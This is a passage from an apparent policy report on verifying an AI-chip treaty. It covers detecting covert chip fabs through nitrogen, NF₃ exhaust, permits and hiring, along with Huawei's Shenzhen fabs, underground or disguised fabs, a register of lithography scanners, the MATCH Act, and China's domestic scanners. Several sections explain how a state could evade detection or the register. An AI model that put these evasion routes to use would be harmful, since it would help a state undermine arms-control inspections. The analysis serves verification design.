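Nitrogen supply is also easier to spot at a large fab than at a small one. Fabs use nitrogen to keep air and moisture away from wafers and to flush out pipes and pumps. A large fab using 50,000 cubic meters an hour needs an air separation plant beside it, with a column tens of meters tall. A line of 1,700 wafers could manage with two or three tanker loads of liquid nitrogen a day, and a line of 300 with one load every two days. Hospitals, food freezers and metal shops receive similar tankers. Purer and rarer gases are better evidence, but they show up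 in purchase records rather than images.

*From Silicon Shield to Carbon Lock-in?* (2022) describes electronic component manufacturing as a heavy user of electricity, water and chemicals. In Taiwan the industry is so large that researchers have used official statistics to compare it with petrochemicals. A single small line would not be detectable in such industry-wide figures.

### Exhaust gases

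Fabs also release gases that few others use. *ForgetMeNot* (Basu Roy, Kanakagiri and colleagues, 2025) traces fluorinated gases to steps throughout the factory, above all etching and the cleaning of deposition chambers. Multi-patterning adds rounds of both. One of the cleaning gases, nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃), has no known natural source. It makes up only about 3 parts per trillion of the air, according to *Fully fluorinated non-carbon compounds NF3 and SF6 as ideal technosignature gases* (Seager, Petkowski and colleagues, 2023).

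Atmospheric scientists already map emissions of these gases. They measure concentrations at a few stations, then use weather models to work out which pattern of emissions best explains the readings. *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia* (Arnold, Manning and colleagues, 2018) did this with data from a single Korean station, Gosan. *Emissions of Perfluorinated Greenhouse Gases in Southeastern China* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method.

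Maps of this kind are too coarse to find a small line. China released about 1,530 tonnes of NF₃ in 2021, with an uncertainty of 200 tonnes. A line of 1,700 wafers a month processes about 20,000 wafers a year. If each wafer needed a kilogram of NF₃ and the fab destroyed 95% of it, the line would release one tonne a year. With no treatment, it would release 20 tonnes, a tenth of the uncertainty. The error can be larger where the stations are badly placed. *Revealing the global emission gaps for fully fluorinated greenhouse gases* uses measurements to estimate Japan's 2015 emissions at 110 tonnes, plus or minus 390, compared with 22–33 tonnes in the official inventories.

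Close to the source, the same gas is much easier to measure. Directly downwind of a ground-level source, the concentration is approximately

C = Q / (π · u · a · b)

where Q is the rate of release, u is the wind speed, and a and b are the sideways and vertical spread of the plume. For one tonne a year in a wind of 5 meters per second, and typical spreads of 570 and 150 meters at a distance of 10 km, the formula gives about 8 parts per trillion. That would more than triple the natural-looking background of 3. At 100 km the excess falls to around 0.2 parts per trillion, which a good monitoring station might just distinguish from normal variation.

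Sampling the air for exhaust gas could be a good way to check a suspected site if the sampler can be placed within a few tens of kilometers downwind, but it is a poor way to search a whole country. It would work best in a region with no electronics industry, whereas around Shenzhen or Shanghai, known fabs and display plants would mask the signal. An operator could also reduce the signal by installing better exhaust treatment or by cleaning the chambers with pure fluorine made on site instead of NF₃.

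The other gases are weaker evidence. Sulfur hexafluoride leaks from high-voltage electrical equipment, and aluminum smelters release most of the world's carbon tetrafluoride. *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* attributes the emissions from western China mainly to aluminum smelting, and a considerable share of those from the richer regions to chip and display manufacturing.

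None of these gases would reliably show which node a fab runs. More patterning steps mean more gas, but recipes and exhaust treatment differ between fabs. Basu Roy and colleagues matched real emissions to within 5%, but they used detailed information about each fab's practices, which outsiders would not have for a secret fab.

### Traffic, permits, tenders and job advertisements

Satellites can see the cranes, concrete trucks and workers' cars at a building site. Building a large fab brings exceptional traffic for years, while traffic for a small line resembles that at any other factory site. Converting an existing building may bring only ordinary-looking trucks.

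Written records can provide details missing from satellite images. A normal fab applies for permits for its electricity, water and exhaust, and the applications often name the chemicals. State-backed companies publish tenders for equipment, and almost every fab advertises for engineers. These records have been very useful for following commercial projects, but they are reliable only if the people who file them are honest. A government that wants secrecy can classify the permit or issue one that describes the fab as a warehouse.

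A false record can still help if someone checks it against the site. In Memphis, local permits allowed xAI 15 temporary gas turbines, and aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. Acid scrubbers on the roof of a building recorded as a warehouse would be a similar discrepancy. But Memphis residents were already unhappy about the data center, and someone commissioned the flight to count the turbines.

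Hiring is harder to fake than a permit because it involves real people. Even a small production line needs a few hundred staff, some of whom must have run an advanced process before. An intelligence service could notice that such engineers have left their jobs and stopped attending conferences. A new employer would have to recruit them from other companies, whereas an established chipmaker could quietly transfer its own. Insiders who might talk are a separate source of evidence, and Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organization small as a way to avoid leaks.

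### How analysts mapped Huawei's fabs

The best public test of these methods is the network of fabs around Shenzhen that analysts link to Huawei. In the October 2024 SemiAnalysis report *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala pieced together some of the links between the companies involved and compared them with satellite images of the companies' sites.

The images showed unrestricted fabs suspiciously close to restricted ones. Pengjin, a startup that makes gallium nitride chips, was building its cleanroom across the street from PengXinWei (PXW), which American suppliers could not freely sell to because it was on the US Entity List. Pengjin was not on the list and could import almost any machine. Pensun, another unlisted company, had a new fab next to an SMIC site. At SMIC, an enclosed bridge with an automated track connected a restricted fab to an unrestricted one, so wafers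 could move between them without going outdoors.

Patel and his co-authors conclude that the neighbors share equipment. This is a reasonable inference from the layout and the incentives, but no image shows a machine or wafer moving between them. Patel's team used financial analysis, not the images, to estimate that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, the fourth-highest total in the world.

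In May 2025, the Financial Times described three sites in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen near Huawei's headquarters, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025). One was Huawei's own plant for 7 nm phone and AI chips, and the toolmaker SiCarrier and the memory maker SwaySure ran the other two. Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* reports that the newspaper compared images from 2022 and April 2025, and that Huawei did not formally own two of the three plants.

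The satellite images showed where the buildings were, how big they were and roughly when work began. They could not have revealed the 7 nm plan or the links to Huawei. For those, the newspaper relied on sources close to the manufacturers and on site visits, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. Consistent with those links, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) later reported that Huawei is working with SwaySure and the Chinese government on a state-backed memory fab in Shenzhen.

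The process node remains uncertain even for companies that analysts have watched for years. Patel et al. call PXW an advanced logic producer, while the Financial Times, using US Commerce Department information, lists it as a legacy logic chipmaker. Both could be right at different times or on different production lines, and a photograph of the roof can't show which node a line runs. Output is just as uncertain. Estimates of China's total advanced capacity for 2025 differ by more than a factor of two, although the main fabs are publicly known.

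The timing is more encouraging, because outsiders had suspicions about three years before large-scale output. Construction in Guanlan began in 2022, and by 2023 there were already rumors that Huawei was involved in five chip plants. In May 2025 the Huawei plant was nearly finished but still at least a year from full operation. However, Huawei allegedly concealed its ownership, not the buildings, which stand in a city full of foreign companies and journalists. SiCarrier kept a low profile for several years, then showed about 30 chipmaking tools at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, which a treaty violator would not do.

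### A comparison with China's missile silos

China's missile silos are a better example of a secret state project. In summer 2021, US researchers used commercial satellite images to find what looked like three large silo fields in the deserts of north-central China. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* counted about 300 suspected silos.

Builders put a shelter over each silo before the most sensitive work started. Most were inflatable domes like those over indoor tennis courts, each covering about 4,100 m². The domes hid the holes but revealed the program, because analysts had seen the same kind of shelter at a known missile training site near Jilantai. Satellite radar penetrated one dome but showed little beyond the framework of its airlock. The researchers examined hundreds of images over three years, and they still described the silos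 as "suspected" after more than 40 of the shelters had come down.

One of these domes is about as large as the building a small chip line would need, and on the edge of a city it would look like a tennis hall. The silos stood out because there were hundreds of similar shelters in empty desert, and analysts already knew what a silo field looked like. A secret fab would be one building, most sensibly placed among thousands of other factories. It could also go into an existing building, whereas silos have to be outdoors.

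Two political scientists writing for Good Authority point out that the US military all but confirmed the silos within days, and had probably known about them for much longer. It may have stayed silent to protect its sources. Public discoveries therefore show only a minimum of what governments can find. But some analysts suspect that China wanted the silos seen, as part of a shell game over how many contain missiles. If so, the case is weaker evidence that a site can be found when a state is determined to hide it.

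### Hiding a fab underground or inside another factory

Vibration is not much of an obstacle to an underground fab, because solid rock far from roads and railways is quieter than most surface sites. Ventilation is harder. A cleanroom recirculates most of its air but has to replace what the tools exhaust, around 70 cubic meters an hour for each square meter of floor. A 3,000 m² cleanroom would need 58 cubic meters a second, which a shaft less than 3 meters wide could carry. A long road tunnel needs considerably more. The exhaust contains acids, solvents and gases that burn on contact with air, so the operator would have to treat it before it reached the surface. The fab would also need 2–6 MW of power, which a buried cable or diesel generators could provide. Neither the air nor the power requirement rules out an underground fab.

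Digging would be the most visible part of building a fab underground. A 3,000 m² cleanroom with its upper and lower levels needs a cavity of about 45,000 m³. Rock takes up 50% more space once broken, so removing it would take some 4,500 truckloads, or about a dozen a day for a year. In the silo fields, the Federation of American Scientists could see excavated soil dumped beside tunnels still under construction. Scher and Thiergart note that states already use geophysical sensors to detect underground building. A state could avoid or disguise much of this digging by using an old mine or military tunnel, or by digging at a working mine, where trucks full of rock are normal.

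Teague and colleagues think an ordinary industrial building is an even easier disguise for a data center, because deliveries and staff attract no attention. Much of this applies to a fab, though its operators also have to explain the chemicals and exhaust. The best cover is therefore a factory that already has both, such as a display plant or a legacy fab. If the host factory draws 50 MW, another 4 MW is within the normal variation of its electricity bill. The host also has treated water, nitrogen, exhaust scrubbers and a reason to employ process engineers.

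Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to remain larger and easier to detect than the hidden data centers they would supply, but this is doubtful for a small line. By their conversion, a year's output of 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 100 MW once installed. The line that made the chips would draw 2–6 MW. A state can divide its data centers among many sites and cannot divide a fab in the same way, but a state that could hide one 10 MW data center could probably also hide the electricity and cooling of a small fab.

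A host factory could not supply all the equipment needed to make AI chips. The exposure machines in a display plant print features thousands of nanometers wide, and most legacy fabs have no immersion scanners. The state would have to bring in those scanners from elsewhere, which would leave records.

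## Keeping track of lithography machines already sold

The lithography scanner is the hardest machine for a secret fab to obtain without leaving a record. The Dutch company ASML has only one significant rival in immersion machines, Nikon of Japan. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that the Netherlands and Japan together had more than 99% of the world market for chip-printing machines in 2019. So apart from machines built in China, almost every scanner has a serial number and a sales contract that a cooperative company could show to inspectors.

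The count has to be nearly perfect to be useful. Inspectors who lost track of a single machine could miss the small line of 1,700 wafers a month, which needs one immersion scanner for only about ten days a month.

### How many machines exist

ASML had shipped roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025, most of them to Taiwan and South Korea. It has never sold one to a customer in mainland China, because the Dutch government has blocked those exports since 2019. ASML has also sold well over a thousand immersion machines since the mid-2000s, and Nikon has sold a smaller number.

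Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimate in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that Chinese buyers probably got about 90 immersion machines in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide that year, including 129 immersion models, and Chinese buyers took 70% of the sales.

The 70% figure may not be exact for immersion machines. A 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party gives 70% as China's share of all ASML's DUV sales, up from 26% in 2022. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, applies the figure to immersion machines alone. If China bought relatively more of the simpler "dry" machines, which print without the film of water, the true number of immersion machines would be below 90.

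Estimates of the whole Chinese fleet are even less precise. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports more than 300 DUV machines running in Chinese fabs, while the American Enterprise Institute refers to "several hundred" immersion machines. A 10% error in a count of 300 would be 30 machines, enough for 30 small secret lines.

| | EUV | Immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|
| Makers outside China | ASML | ASML (about 90% of shipments), Nikon |
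| Machines sold worldwide | about 300 | well over 1,000 |
| In mainland China | no imported machines | probably 300 or more |
| Price | $150–400 million | roughly $55–80 million |

The fleet also has spare capacity. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that one scanner could make at most 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. At 40 immersion passes per wafer, 90 scanners could process 450,000 wafers a month, ten times SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. That ceiling assumes the scanners never stop, and many of them are used for older nodes. Even so, a large chipmaker could probably give up one scanner without a visible drop in output.

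### What the maker can see

These machines are hard to move. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in some 40 freight containers, which fill three cargo jets. ASML's newest and largest model comes in about 250 crates, and 250 engineers need around six months to install it. An immersion machine is smaller, but it still weighs tens of tonnes and needs weeks of adjustment. ASML's engineers normally do this work, so the company knows the building where each machine was first installed.

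After selling a machine, ASML learns about it mostly through servicing. A visiting engineer sees where the machine is, how heavily the fab has used it and whether anyone has altered it. CNAS, relying on one unnamed expert, reports that ASML's immersion machines need specialized maintenance about every six months. The American Enterprise Institute gives the same figure but took it from CNAS.

Remote monitoring depends more on the customer. A scanner logs its exposures, alignment errors and faults, and the maker's engineers can use the logs to diagnose problems remotely. But the fab controls the network connection and has reason to restrict it, because the logs would reveal production volumes and details of its process. An owner who wanted to hide a machine would disconnect it from the network. ASML would then notice only that the customer had stopped sending data, ordering parts and asking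 for visits, which also happens when a fab retires a machine or finds a cheaper repair firm.

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely shut down TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML has not published how this would work, and the report did not cover the immersion machines that Chinese fabs own.

A remote command can't disable a scanner that is disconnected from the network, but a built-in timer could shut it down unless someone entered a new code from the maker every few months. An owner with physical access and skilled engineers could eventually replace the control software, so this kind of lock could at best delay a country that cheated on a treaty. The United States restricted software for unlocking DUV machines for multi-patterning in December 2024, and the American Enterprise Institute cites reports that Chinese engineers then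 developed their own tools to do it. China would also be unlikely to accept a Dutch off switch on machines that make so many of its chips.

### Building the register

A treaty body could instead keep a register of every machine. Negotiators would first have to decide which types to include. EUV and immersion models are the minimum, but a dry 193 nm machine with a numerical aperture of 0.93 can in theory print lines about 104 nm apart, so two exposures would be enough for the wires of a 28 nm chip, which are 90 nm apart. Including all DUV machines would nearly triple the work, judging by ASML's 2024 shipments. A reasonable compromise would be to add only the newest dry machines, which align successive patterns about as well as immersion models do.

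Each state would then declare its machines, including those in storage, in laboratories or out of order. For each machine, it would give the model, serial number, owner, building and position on the floor. It would also list the serial numbers of the lens, light source and wafer stage (the part that carries the wafer under the lens), because these parts are difficult to replace and an owner can swap them between machines.

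The declaration is worth little until someone checks it against outside records. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how an early system of nuclear inspections concentrated on the facilities that states declared, and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Scanners offer a better check than most goods because so few companies sold them. ASML and Nikon would give the treaty body their delivery records, and for each country inspectors would calculate

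U = S + B − X − Z − V

where S is the number of machines that the makers delivered, B is second-hand imports, X is exports, Z is machines scrapped with proof and V is machines that inspectors have seen. U is the number unaccounted for, and it should be exactly zero. Nuclear inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies when they measure powders and liquids. A scanner is a single large object, so any remainder is either a missing machine or a clerical mistake that someone can trace.

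Inspectors would have to visit every machine at least once. Random sampling works for AI chips because a violation must involve thousands of them to be useful, but a cheater needs only one scanner. If one of 300 declared machines is missing, a random check of 100 has a one-in-three chance of catching it. Checking all of them is practical. A team checking four machines a day would finish 300 in 75 days, and ten teams could cover the world's EUV and immersion machines in a couple of months.

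On the first visit, the team would attach tamper-evident seals to the frame and the main modules, along with a small battery-powered motion sensor. A working wafer stage accelerates hard enough that its vibrations would show the machine was running. The sensor would only need to report once a day, because dismantling and moving a scanner takes days at least. It wouldn't need to connect to the machine's computers, which should make it easier for fabs to accept.

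A sealed counter on the light source would record how much a lithography machine is used. The laser in an immersion scanner fires about 6,000 pulses a second, and one pass over a wafer takes very roughly 30,000 pulses. The small line described above would need about 2 billion pulses a month, while a machine declared idle should record almost none. To avoid revealing how many wafers a fab processes, counters on working machines might report only whether the total fell within a declared range. Comparing counts with wafer records could also help expose secret runs inside declared fabs.

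Owners would give notice before moving a machine, perhaps 30 days ahead. Inspectors would seal the crates, and another team would check the serial numbers after reassembly. For exports, both countries would report the transfer, so a machine removed from one country's records would have to appear in the other's.

The last entry in the register for each machine records its destruction. A scrap dealer's receipt is weak evidence of this, since the dealer may have sold the lens. Inspectors would need to watch the owner destroy the lens, stage and light source, or keep any part they did not see destroyed on the register as a separate item.

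### How a state could get around the register

Cheating is easiest in the first declaration. ASML's records can prove that it delivered a machine in 2012, but the owner could claim, sometimes truthfully, to have scrapped it in 2021 and lost the paperwork. This excuse would be less plausible for much of China's fleet, because China bought so many machines recently and very few companies scrap a two-year-old scanner. According to IO+, Chinese firms bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

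Tracing a machine inside China is harder than proving its sale. The House committee quotes a letter by members of Congress saying that American officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to check on exported equipment, which can take weeks or months to arrange, and that Chinese security personnel escort them. That delay would give an owner time to put a machine back in its declared place. A treaty would have to give inspectors faster access, and the motion sensors would have to monitor the machines during the weeks between visits. The enclosed bridge between two of SMIC's fabs also shows why the register should record each machine's position on the floor and not just its address.

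Scanners are also hard to track on the second-hand market, because chipmakers sell old ones through brokers and leasing companies, and the manufacturer may never learn who bought them. More than a thousand immersion machines are outside China, some of them nearly 20 years old. The oldest align patterns too poorly for a 7 nm-class process, but they could be good enough for the 28 nm chips that a patient cheater might accept. A register covering only China would therefore miss machines that a front company bought elsewhere, for example in a country that had not joined the agreement.

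A state could also import a scanner in pieces. The American Enterprise Institute treats this as a real risk and recommends controls on vital components as well as whole machines, though it notes that assembling a scanner from parts is much harder than buying one. There is stronger evidence that fabs use parts to upgrade scanners they already have. The House committee cites a December 2025 Financial Times report that Chinese fabs were improving older ASML machines with second-hand components and hired engineers, well enough to make 7 nm phone and AI chips. These upgrades don't show that anyone can build a scanner from spares, but they do show that major parts are traded, so registering only the frame's serial number would not be enough.

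The hidden machine would then have to run without its manufacturer's support. CNAS says that only ASML can provide the specialized maintenance, and that China's immersion fleet would degrade significantly within a year without it. The upgrades weaken that claim, since engineers who can replace major components on a scanner can presumably also do some of its routine maintenance. CNAS was also considering commercial fabs, which lose money whenever a scanner stops. A secret line that uses its scanner ten days a month could tolerate it being broken more than half the time. Its operator could keep a second scanner for spare parts, but would then have to hide two machines from the register.

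A hidden scanner would probably run for several years, though its alignment would worsen and its yield would fall. A register of machines already sold would still make cheating considerably harder. The state would have to fail to account for a machine to inspectors' satisfaction, or build one from parts bought in a market that other governments can watch.

### Servicing bans and the MATCH Act

Current policy aims to deny China these machines, not to track them. The Netherlands bans EUV exports to China and requires licenses for the more advanced immersion models. TrendForce notes that Japan has controlled 23 categories of chipmaking equipment, including lithography, since July 2023. But CNAS points out that only the most advanced immersion machines are off limits to the whole country. Controls on the others apply to particular companies, so most Chinese firms can still buy them. Restricted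 firms can use machines they bought before the controls or get others from unrestricted firms.

The House committee gives the example of Huali Microelectronics, a Chinese chipmaker that was reportedly preparing a 7 nm line in Shanghai while neither the United States nor its allies restricted sales to that fab. The committee warns that a new fab may already have all the tools it needs by the time governments agree that it is advanced.

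The American Enterprise Institute proposes basing controls on what a machine can do instead of what its buyer declares. Regulators would set thresholds for measurable properties such as aperture and alignment accuracy, apply a presumption of denial to every buyer in China, and stop the maker from servicing machines above the thresholds. These thresholds would also suit a treaty register, since a state couldn't keep a capable machine off the list by labeling it a 28 nm tool.

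Several of these ideas are in the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026. According to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a summary from the sponsor's office, the bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anywhere in China. It would also restrict exports to, and servicing at, all fabs run by five Chinese chipmakers (SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT and YMTC). The Senate text calls for allies to require licenses for servicing at such sites and to deny those licenses as a matter of policy.

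Allies would have 150 days to comply. After that, Washington would apply its own rules to foreign machines because they contain American technology, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. ASML's light sources, for example, come from its California subsidiary Cymer. A company that kept servicing Chinese fabs could in theory face fines, lose access to American technology or have assets seized.

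As of early December 2026, the bill was not law. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that lawmakers want to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress was expected to take up that month, and that the Dutch cabinet was preparing for it to pass. The Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, in June, but its trade minister objected at the time to limits on servicing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*. Dutch members of parliament later warned Congress in a letter that it risked undermining the technological lead it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Days later, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)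 reported that the prime minister would appeal to Congress directly.

A servicing ban would conflict with a register. The maker's engineers are among the few outsiders who regularly see scanners up close in Chinese fabs, and their visits and parts orders would be some of the best evidence of where each machine is. If the ban worked as CNAS expects, China would have fewer working machines, but other governments would know less about them. Chinese fabs would also train more people to repair scanners without ASML, and a secret production line would need people with those skills. An export-control official could reasonably accept that trade-off, but a treaty negotiator should be more reluctant, at least while the machines still run.

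Beijing could obstruct either approach. IO+ reports that decrees China adopted in 2026 threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML might be unable to obey both governments. A register China had agreed to would avoid this conflict, but China would have to let Dutch and Japanese companies share their customer records.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitutes

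ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). IO+ reports a related worry that Chinese chipmakers cut off from ASML's servicing would take apart, modify and copy the scanners they already have. Both arguments serve ASML's financial interest, since China accounted for nearly a third of its revenue in 2025 and up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, according to IO+.

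CNAS replies that China has pursued its own chip industry for over a decade and that new restrictions won't change that aim. Losing foreign maintenance would instead force China to divide a limited pool of lithography engineers between repairing old machines and developing new ones. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee, goes further and argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build up its own industry whatever happens.

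CNAS is probably right about China's aims, but the speed of substitution also depends on what Chinese fabs choose to buy. A new scanner improves when a chipmaker runs it in production and reports what goes wrong, and CNAS notes that chipmakers have trouble introducing new tools into their lines. A fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to put up with that trouble. Chinese chipmakers spent $38 billion with the five largest foreign equipment suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, despite their government's push for domestic tools. Cutting off these sales would give Chinese toolmakers captive customers, but none of these sources estimates how many years that would save them.

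A Chinese copy of an ASML machine would matter more to an inspector than to an export-control official, because it would be missing from the sales records used to build the register. It could be slower and less reliable than ASML's machine and still be good enough for a secret production line.

An agreement could give China a reason to keep buying machines that outsiders can count. Members might allow sales and servicing only for registered machines, and let a fab buy a new scanner after inspectors watched it destroy an old one. The fleet would stay the same size, although newer machines would make it somewhat more capable. These terms would be looser than the consensus rule in the MIRI draft. They would also leave a gap in the count unless China's toolmakers opened their sales records on the same terms as ASML and Nikon.

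## China's own lithography machines and chipmaking tools

In July 2026, news reports named a state-owned company in Shanghai that had begun building immersion scanners in series. These machines would not appear in ASML's or Nikon's sales records. China also has a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. Both projects are years behind ASML, and most forecasts estimate when they will catch up commercially. An inspector needs to know when a Chinese machine will be good enough for one small secret line, which will probably happen sooner.

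### Immersion scanners from Shanghai

According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), two state-owned shareholders set up the company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital, and it has no website. It took in engineers from two older scanner projects, one at Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which was founded in 2002 to build a Chinese scanner, and the other at Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the toolmaker SiCarrier.

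Aishengna plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. By comparison, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts ASML's output at about 130 a year. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that Yuliangsheng aims to produce 12 machines in 2026. The two companies share an address, so the two figures may describe the same machines. Outsiders therefore don't know the first year's planned output to within a factor of two.

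Five machines would have little effect on the chip market but could greatly help an undeclared fab. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China's Lithography Leap* counts an immersion scanner as fit for high-volume manufacturing if it prints at least 140 wafers an hour. A Chinese machine that printed 100 an hour and was broken half the time would still complete 36,000 exposures in a 720-hour month, enough for 900 wafers at 40 exposures each. Two such machines could supply the small line of 1,700 wafers a month.

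Precision is the harder requirement. Multi-patterning depends on overlay, the accuracy with which a scanner places one pattern on top of another. If a fab uses two exposures to print wires that repeat every 40 nm, the gaps between them should all be 20 nm. An overlay error of 3 nm makes one gap 17 nm and the next 23 nm. ASML's immersion machines have had the same maximum aperture since 2007, and much of the difference between its 28 nm-class and 7 nm-class models is in overlay.

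A secret line could make up for some imprecision by taking more time. Until the fab etches a layer, it can wash off a misaligned print and try again. Commercial fabs avoid this because it uses up scanner hours, but a small line has hours to spare. Reprinting wouldn't help with distortions that the machine repeats every time.

Techzine reports that SMIC is testing a Chinese 28 nm scanner, using multi-patterning to make 7 nm-class chips. No yield figure is public, and a test can run for years without leading to production. But a fab that can make some working 7 nm-class dies on a Chinese scanner has most of what it needs to make undeclared AI chips slowly.

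The machines still depend on foreign parts. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) mentions critical components from Japan and delays at Chinese suppliers. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese model uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

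The lenses may come from used ASML scanners. If so, each new Chinese machine uses up an old one, and the world's total number of immersion scanners doesn't grow. That limit would disappear once a Chinese company could make the lens itself, so a domestic lens would be a bigger problem for an inspector than the start of production in Shanghai.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

The EUV project is further from use. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had finished a prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's most advanced machine is about the size of a school bus. At the time of the report, the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think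 2030 is more realistic.

Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Some parts came from older ASML scanners, and others came from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes via intermediary companies that hid the buyer. Reuters' sources also described export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble EUV and DUV parts, with a camera over each desk and a bonus for success. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes that involves thousands of engineers.

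Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that Chinese EUV lithography was in development but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

### Why a prototype is years from production

In the same month, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that 90% of its components are Chinese and that the company expects to need three to five years to commercialize it.

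The source uses the same basic method as ASML's. A laser turns tiny droplets of molten tin into plasma at about 200,000 °C, and a curved mirror collects the EUV light the plasma gives off. ASML's machines do this 50,000 times a second. Dim light sources held EUV lithography back for years, according to IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography's Prospects Are Brightening*.

The time a scanner needs for one wafer is roughly

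t = m + k/P

where m is the time spent moving the wafer, P is the power of the source and k depends on the mirrors and on how much light the coating needs. ASML's first volume-production model had a source of about 250 watts and printed about 125 wafers an hour, or one every 29 seconds. If 12 of those seconds went on movement, k is about 4,250 watt-seconds. A 15-watt source in the same machine would print around 12 wafers an hour. Reaching the 90 an hour that the RAND Forecasting Initiative requires of an EUV machine would take about 150 watts, ten times Langdao Silex's figure. ASML now uses around 500 watts or more and, as Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* describes, is developing a 1,000-watt source.

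A secret line would need far less throughput. A 5 nm-class chip takes about 14 EUV exposures, so a line making 300 wafers a month would need 4,200. One machine with a weak light source, running at 12 exposures an hour, could do that in 15 days. A line making 1,700 wafers a month would need nearly three such machines running around the clock. Source power is therefore probably not the deciding factor for a small producer.

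The mirrors are harder to work around. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and be focused by mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so after some 11 reflections, including one off the mask, about 2% is left (0.7¹¹). With mirrors that reflect 65%, only 0.9% is left, which cuts the machine's speed by more than half. The mirrors must also be smooth to a fraction of a nanometer, or they blur the pattern, and Zeiss takes months to make them. Reuters' sources blame optics for most of the prototype's lag. A state institute in Changchun got the light through the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement.

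Tin from the plasma also dirties the collecting mirror. *High-power LPP-EUV source for semiconductor HVM* (2022) reports that the Japanese company Gigaphoton, which spent years on a rival source, measured a loss of reflectivity of less than 0.15% per billion pulses at about 125 watts. At the full 0.15%, the mirror would lose half its reflectivity after about 460 billion pulses, or three and a half months of continuous running at 50,000 pulses a second. An operator therefore needs a supply of clean mirrors. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) lists long-term stability and output power as Langdao Silex's main problems.

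In an ASML machine, the wafer stage positions the wafer to within a nanometer and checks and corrects its position 20,000 times a second, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* Vibration, heat from the light and slight warping of the wafer all add to the overlay error. A dim light source makes some of these effects worse because the wafer sits in the machine for minutes.

Each subsystem can work alone in a laboratory long before the whole machine works reliably in a fab. ASML had its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but its customers didn't sell chips made with the technology until 2019. Many of the faults only showed up when chipmakers ran large numbers of real wafers. *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, who makes the same distinction for immersion machines between delivering a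 scanner and qualifying it to run around the clock for a year.

### Optimistic and sceptical readings

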